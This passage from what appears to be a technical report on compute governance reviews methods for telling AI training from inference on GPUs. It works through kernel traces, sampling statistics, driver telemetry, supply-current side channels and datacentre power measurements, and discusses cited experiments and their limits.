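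This job's trace would contain no autograd events or backward attention, but the shapes and order of its operations would still be evidence of training. The update for a down projection multiplies saved activations by the approximate gradient and sums over tokens, which would produce a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. An AdamW step or gradient descent with momentum then changes the weights.

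Fused and custom kernels cause the same difficulty in ordinary training, because their names may not indicate that they compute gradients. Finding no match in a list of suspicious names is therefore weak evidence that no training took place. An inspector needs to use shapes or position in the layer to identify what the kernels that take up most of the time compute. The time spent in the remaining unidentified kernels then limits how much training could have taken place. A backward pass takes about two-thirds of a training step, so if unidentified kernels take up 1% of a GPU's time, ordinary training can have taken up at most about 1.5%.

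### How many windows and GPUs to sample

Detailed traces are usually short because they record so many events. A server that runs 320 kernels in each 7-millisecond decode step produces about four billion kernel events per GPU per day. Collecting hardware counters for each kernel adds even more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that does this and increases a job's running time by 1,200–5,300%, which would stretch a one-second training step to between 13 and 54 seconds.

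Suppose an event of duration d happens once in every period P, and the inspector starts a recording of length w at a random moment. The recording catches at least part of the event if the event begins during the recording, or up to d before it. The probability is therefore

(w + d) / P, up to a maximum of 1

If a very short optimizer step runs every 30 seconds, a 5-second window has about a 17% chance of including one. If the windows are independent, the probability that n of them all miss is (1 − 0.167)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 17.

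| Event | Duration | Period | Chance for one 5-second window | Windows for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW step after every pass | 0.009 s | 1 s | 100% | 1 |
| AdamW step after 16 passes | 0.009 s | 16 s | 31% | 8 |
| Short optimizer step | Near zero | 30 s | 17% | 17 |
| Training stage of the *OriGent* job | 54 min | 7.2 h | 12.5% | 23 |

The best way to divide up the recording time depends on the event. One continuous 30-second recording is certain to catch an optimizer step that occurs every 30 seconds, whereas seventeen 5-second windows take 85 seconds in total and could still miss it. But for the *OriGent* job, 23 short windows at random moments take less than two minutes in total and do far better than the single hour-long recording considered earlier. The moments have to be random because recordings exactly ten minutes apart would all fall at the same point of a 30-second cycle,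 so if one missed the step, they all would.

The inspector also has to choose which GPUs to record. If 1% of a fleet is training, a random sample needs 299 GPUs to include at least one training GPU with 95% probability. If a recording of a training GPU has only a 17% chance of catching the optimizer step, the inspector needs about 1,800 recordings. The inspector should make them at different times, because GPUs training the same model run the optimizer step at the same time.

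Shavit gives a similar calculation for chips that save occasional snapshots of their memory. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year out of 100,000 H100s. For a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, they would need to examine 24,300. Enforcing a lower limit on the size of training runs therefore requires many more inspections. A chip examined today would also still hold evidence from last week, whereas a profiler trace covers only the time when the profiler was on.

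Sampling more often cannot compensate for GPUs missing from the inspector's list. Shavit limits the guarantee to chips that their owner allows inspectors to monitor. Some GPUs that contribute to training may also never run a backward pass. Ma and colleagues propose using idle servers to speed up pretraining on another machine. At each training step, the servers receive the current weights, run forward passes on perturbed copies, and return an estimate of how sharply the loss curves along each weight. The training machine computes the true gradient and uses the estimate to scale its update. With this method, a model with 770 million weights took 3.9 hours instead of 7.5 to reach the loss of a 20,000-step AdamW run. The team simulated the servers on the same eight H100s used for training, so nobody has yet shown the gain on a real serving cluster. In such a system, a trace from the servers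 would contain only forward computation, although they contribute to every update. The best clue that they were contributing to training would be the frequent arrival of new weights.

### From decode kernels to ordinary serving

Paged attention, cache writes and sampling in a trace are evidence that the GPU is generating text, but not that it is serving users, because training can also involve generating text. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the rewards came from generated answers, so decoding was part of the training. Reinforcement-learning rollouts are another example.

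Generating a training dataset separates the two activities more completely. A developer gives a finished model a large set of prompts, keeps the good answers, and later trains another model on them. Generation runs only forward passes, using prefill, decode and sampling like any other batch job. Unlike a rollout engine, the generator doesn't receive new weights every few minutes.

Generating training data with a model can be a large part of the computing that goes into a new model. Leaving attention aside, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If one 8-billion-weight model generates the data and another of the same size trains on it once, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If a 70-billion-weight model generates the data for the smaller one, generation takes 140 billion operations per token and training takes 48 billion,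 so about three-quarters of the work looks like inference. Discarding some of the generated answers raises that share further.

This is harder to inspect than rollouts because the text can sit in storage for months before it is used for training. Even a complete trace of every GPU in the world on the day of generation might contain no training on it. A company may also decide to train on customer conversations a year after they took place, and a kernel trace from the time of the conversations could not show that decision. To find out whether generated text becomes training data, an inspector would have to follow it through storage records and the data lists of later training runs.

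### What a clean trace supports

Despite these objections, the absence of training kernels is good evidence against sustained training with backpropagation on the sampled fleet while the recordings were made, if they cover a random sample of times and GPUs and the inspector can identify nearly all the kernels. It is also good evidence against a large pretraining run there, since pretraining still depends on backpropagation.

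The strength of the evidence depends on the sampling. Suppose the inspector starts with a 10% probability that a particular GPU is training with a 30-second update period, and looks only for the optimizer step. By Bayes' rule, one 5-second window without an optimizer step lowers this probability to 8.5%, and 17 independent windows without one lower it to about 0.5%. Finding no backward kernels as well would lower it much faster, because during training those kernels run for most of each period.

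The same clean trace is little evidence against fine-tuning with evolution strategies unless the inspector has also checked for weight-shaped noise and repeated changes to the weights. It also can't rule out that the GPUs produced data, or answered queries, for training elsewhere. Enforcing a rule that counts such work as training requires evidence about where the outputs went. Inspectors can rely much more on kernel traces if the rule restricts only large pretraining runs, as long as they have a complete list of the GPUs.

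## Experiments that tell training from inference

Several teams have tried to recognize training without reading the program that runs it. They measured physical or driver-level effects of kernels, such as power draw or the timing of driver calls, rather than the kernels' names. No published study appears to separate training from inference by kernel or operator names, so nobody has measured how often a signature such as a backward attention kernel appears in each workload.

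The closest work is *InferNet* (2023), which identifies a neural network's architecture from aggregate profiles of GPU kernels, without using the order in which they ran. Such profiles would probably also help to identify a workload, but that needs a separate test.

Simple thresholds on how busy a GPU is do not separate training from inference. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a monitoring tool that labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" when its matrix units are active at least 50% of the time and its processing units at least 60%. It lists both training and large-scale inference as examples of this class. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in arithmetic intensity on an H100, where 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried fell within the range of training. GPT-2 prefill in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while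 decode stayed memory-bound. A classifier therefore has to use how the measurements change over time.

### Telemetry once per second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded, once per second, nine signals that NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports for any recent GPU: how busy the chip and its memory are, the memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing.

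A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, classified each 30-second window using 166 features, including averages, variability and signs of repetition. Windows from one run never appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. The classifier was right for 98.2% of windows. Of the windows it labelled as training, 97.4% were training (its precision), and it found 98.9% of the training windows (its recall).

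The precision figure would be much lower on a typical fleet, because well over half of the runs in the experiment were training. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of non-training windows, and this rate does carry over. In Bayes' rule, *a* is then 0.989 and *b* is 0.031. If 10% of windows come from training, a flagged window has a 78% chance of being training. If only 1% do, the chance is 25%. At this rate, a GPU that never trains would produce about 88 false alarms a day, although the errors would probably cluster in a few kinds of work. An inspector can raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

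When Rahman and Tajdari left each GPU model out of the fitting data in turn and tested on it, accuracy was at least 99.4% every time. This is higher than the overall figure, probably because the fitting data still included the same workloads on other GPUs. Unfamiliar software therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar hardware does.

It is less clear what the classifier recognizes. One reading per second cannot show a 9-millisecond AdamW step, so the classifier must rely on slower effects, such as changes in memory use and repetition in the power draw. Rahman and Tajdari emphasize energy, because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy per token as a forward pass. But NVML doesn't report how many tokens a GPU has processed, and an inference server that handles three times as many tokens could use as much energy. They also credit the classifier with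 recognizing all-gathers and reduce-scatters on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected these operations indirectly.

NVML readings also pass through software that the operator controls. To check their accuracy, Rahman and Tajdari compared the reported power with a smart plug's readings on one desktop computer. For ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that NVML reported. This supports the NVML readings when nobody has tampered with the software, but an inspector who doesn't trust the operator needs their own instrument.

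### The optimizer step in supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times per second. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA tuning and training with gradient accumulation, ten times each, for 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings of non-AI work, such as sorting and Fourier transforms, bring the total to 930. Each recording lasts five seconds.

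Their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its fitting data. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The very high sampling rate was unnecessary. Nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still 95% when they kept only one sample in 256.

The optimizer update was the clearest mark of training. It is memory-bound, and in the recordings it appears as a short quiet stretch between louder forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp measure this stretch with

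dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

where both quantities describe the strength of the current signal. If the median is 10 units and the lowest average is 4, the depth is 0.6. Forward and backward passes alone give values near zero. An idle GPU is quiet too, so a second condition requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10,000 cycles per second, which holds for the optimizer update but not for idling. The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so strictly speaking a dip means that the current fluctuates less. Average power may fall at the same time, but this probe can't measure it.

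The backward pass stands out much less than the optimizer update. The share of signal power above 20 kHz was 1.47% in the optimizer update, compared with 0.45% in the backward pass, 0.41% in the forward pass and 0.39% in inference. The phases differ more below about 200 Hz. In a kernel trace, however, the backward pass is easier to detect than the optimizer update.

Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, which is the most important limit on the 97% figure. Gargiulo and Kulp set the amount of gradient accumulation so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds wherever the recording began. Most models accumulated over four passes, and three models over two or three. With the sixteen passes of the earlier example, about two-thirds of five-second recordings would miss the update. The experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would do on those recordings,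 where it would have to rely on the backward pass.

The inference recordings contain forward passes like those of prefill, at the same batch sizes as training, but no decode. This makes the comparison harder, because prefill is the part of serving that most resembles training. But it also means the classifier's fitting data included no examples of a server generating text.

### Fitting a model only to permitted work

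Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did record decode. In this method, the operator declares what the GPU will do, and the inspector records examples of that work and checks whether later recordings resemble them. The inspector needs no examples of training to build the detector.

Kimpson used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives high scores to windows that are isolated after few splits. He fitted it only to decode, prefill and idling, and used separate recordings of decode and idling to set the score above which a window counts as suspicious. The full dataset contains 62 runs, with 23.4 hours of electrical current measurements from one H200, all using the same small model of 168 million weights.

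The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run continuously, it raised an alarm if three of five successive windows looked suspicious. It detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson placed between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because 8.35 of those hours were idling, only about 28 minutes were decode, and there was no prefill. With no alarms in 28 minutes, the true rate for decode could be as high as 6.3 alarms per hour at 95% confidence. The detection figure has the same limitation as the earlier experiment, because Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete optimizer step and excluded windows with part of a step from the detection rates.

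An alarm from this detector means the GPU did undeclared work, which need not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that computed updates but discarded them, so the model learned nothing. Kernel traces of attribution workloads are ambiguous in the same way. This matters less under a rule that requires operators to declare all their work, because any undeclared work then calls for an explanation.

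The reference recordings have to cover all normal activity. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the detector flagged all prefill, which is at least an obvious error. In a worse case, the fitting data contained only decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. Idling differed so much from decode that the threshold rose above the scores of training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising a false alarm. Running the monitors on known training exposed the fault, because the working one flagged all of it and the faulty one only 0.17%. The recordings should also span several days. A detector fitted to about four minutes of decode from one day flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days.

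Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings, using fewer features and a lower sampling rate. It reached 91% accuracy on their data, compared with 97% for the original. On the new recordings, a version fitted to ordinary work misclassified 2.4% of prefill windows as training. A version whose fitting data also included disguised training misclassified all of them. Neither version classified any decode as training, although the fitting data contained no decode. Decode therefore seems easy to distinguish from training in traces of electrical current as well as in kernel traces, and prefill remains the main source of false alarms.

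### The training cycle at a building's power meter

An inspector may be able to measure only the power drawn by a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the periodic pattern that training on many GPUs produces in that measurement. In their model, power is high during the forward and backward passes and drops about once a second, while the GPUs combine their gradients. The low-power phase is communication here, whereas in the single-GPU recordings it was the optimizer.

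This rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one hot or faulty chip can slow the whole job for hours. A test for one fixed frequency then fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a tracking method from sonar, which finds the most likely path of a changing frequency through five minutes of readings. If the operator doesn't try to hide training, the method detects at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of inference cases. The meter only needs to take two readings per second.

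All of this evidence comes from simulation. The training model follows an earlier study of grid stability, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and treat decode as irregular noise with no steady frequency. That assumption is reasonable at this time scale, because the 7-millisecond decode steps of the running example repeat about 140 times per second, far too fast for such a meter, and the mix of requests keeps changing. But the result partly depends on this assumption, and real services might have slower rhythms that the model omits. Real training may also have a weaker rhythm than in the simulation, since sharded jobs overlap much of their communication with computation. The method detects any load that repeats about once a second, including work that isn't training.

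Power measurements are less useful for estimating how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power alone only weakly constrains the amount, because the energy an operation uses varies so much with the number format and the data.

### Driver calls, hardware counters and their cost

Other methods observe the GPU through its software. Gogela (2025), in *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, attached monitoring programs to NVIDIA's driver in the operating system. The frequency and timing of driver calls form a fingerprint. The talk's abstract says this fingerprint can identify training, inference and cryptocurrency mining "with high accuracy", but gives no figures. Programs can usually launch GPU kernels without calling this driver each time, so the fingerprints probably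 reflect memory allocation and setup more than individual backward or optimizer kernels.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send puzzles to a GPU and time its answers. A slow answer suggests that the GPU is busy with other work, but doesn't show whether that work is training.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware counters to check models on a provider's GPUs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy. The public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a different task, testing whether a served model is at least or at most as large as the provider claims. It tests the lower limit with counters recorded while the model generates a single token during decode. Neither task requires distinguishing training from inference,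 but the second suggests that counters from decode kernels contain information about a model's dimensions, even without the kernels' names.

Wave, the system with the 1,200–5,300% overhead mentioned earlier, gets its counters from Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari consider this tool, which is meant for debugging individual kernels, too inefficient to run continuously.

Most of this cost is specific to detailed counters, and other kinds of monitoring are far cheaper:

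| Method | What it records | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| NVML, once per second | Nine signals for the whole GPU | None measurable |
| Production tracing at Facebook | Timeline of GPU activity | "Very low" |
| Xtrace | Phases inside one kernel | About 3% of kernel time |
| Nsight Compute, as used by Wave | 24 counters for each kernel | 1,200–5,300% |

Facebook's tracing, described in the 2019 presentation *Optimizing Facebook AI Workloads for NVIDIA GPUs*, used the same NVIDIA interface that supplies kernel events to many profilers. Engineers could switch it on for production jobs without preparing them first. *Xtrace* (2026) inserts probes into compiled kernels, including those that NVIDIA ships without source code. The probes added 2.6–3.1% to the running time of one attention kernel on a B300. That kernel's name ends in `flash_fprop_f16`, where `fprop` stands for forward propagation,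 so the name alone identifies it as forward attention.

Some counters also add little overhead. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) measures matrix-unit activity through DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, and combines it with the clock speed to estimate how much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in use. This requires no changes to the monitored programs. The estimate could help an inspector check a limit on total operations, but it does not directly show whether those operations were training. Recording a timeline of kernel names adds much less overhead than the counters in Wave, so overhead is not a good reason for the lack of experiments with kernel names.

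### Visible phases and untested scales

The experiments differ considerably in which phases they can distinguish:

| Study | Backward pass | Optimizer step | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Not separated from the rest of training | Too short for one reading per second | Not separated from the rest of inference |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Similar to the forward pass at high frequencies | Clearest mark of training | Not recorded |
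| Kimpson | Not separated | Complete in every scored training window | Easy to distinguish, but tested for only 28 minutes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Part of the simulated high-power phase | Not simulated separately | Simulated as irregular noise |
| Xu and colleagues, *Wave* | Not tested | Not tested | Counters depend on the model's size |

None of them isolates the backward pass as a signature, although it takes up most of a training step.

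Model size and the number of GPUs could change the optimizer signal as well. The fused AdamW step for Llama 3 8B takes about 9 milliseconds when eight H100s share it. Even if the current stopped fluctuating during the step, the 20-millisecond average would fall by only about 45%, which is close to the thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47 that Gargiulo and Kulp used. With a trillion weights spread over 10,000 GPUs, each GPU would update 100 million weights in about 0.9 milliseconds, and the dip would be less than 5%. Large jobs also pause to exchange gradients around the update, which could make the quiet period longer and easier to find. Both current studies used a single GPU, so they recorded no gradient reduction and can't settle this.

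Rahman and Tajdari tested larger setups, with up to eight GPUs in one machine and training runs of models with up to 70 billion weights. In their multi-GPU training tests, the detection rate was at least 99.6%. They did not test training across several machines or a server with many simultaneous users. The missing server test may matter more for false alarms, because a busy server mixes prefill and decode in changing proportions, while a test program often repeats one request.

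The error rates are also weak evidence about other inference workloads, because the studies tested so few kinds. Gargiulo and Kulp's 170 inference recordings come from only 17 models, so they are closer to 17 independent cases. If those models were a random sample and none caused a false alarm, the inspector could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of similar models would. For Rahman and Tajdari's 40 inference workloads, the limit would be about 7%. Kimpson used one model, which gives almost no information about others.

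These figures also apply only to operators who don't disguise their workloads. Detection mostly stayed high when the teams tested deliberate disguises, but in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case it fell to 43% for a disguise missing from the fitting data.
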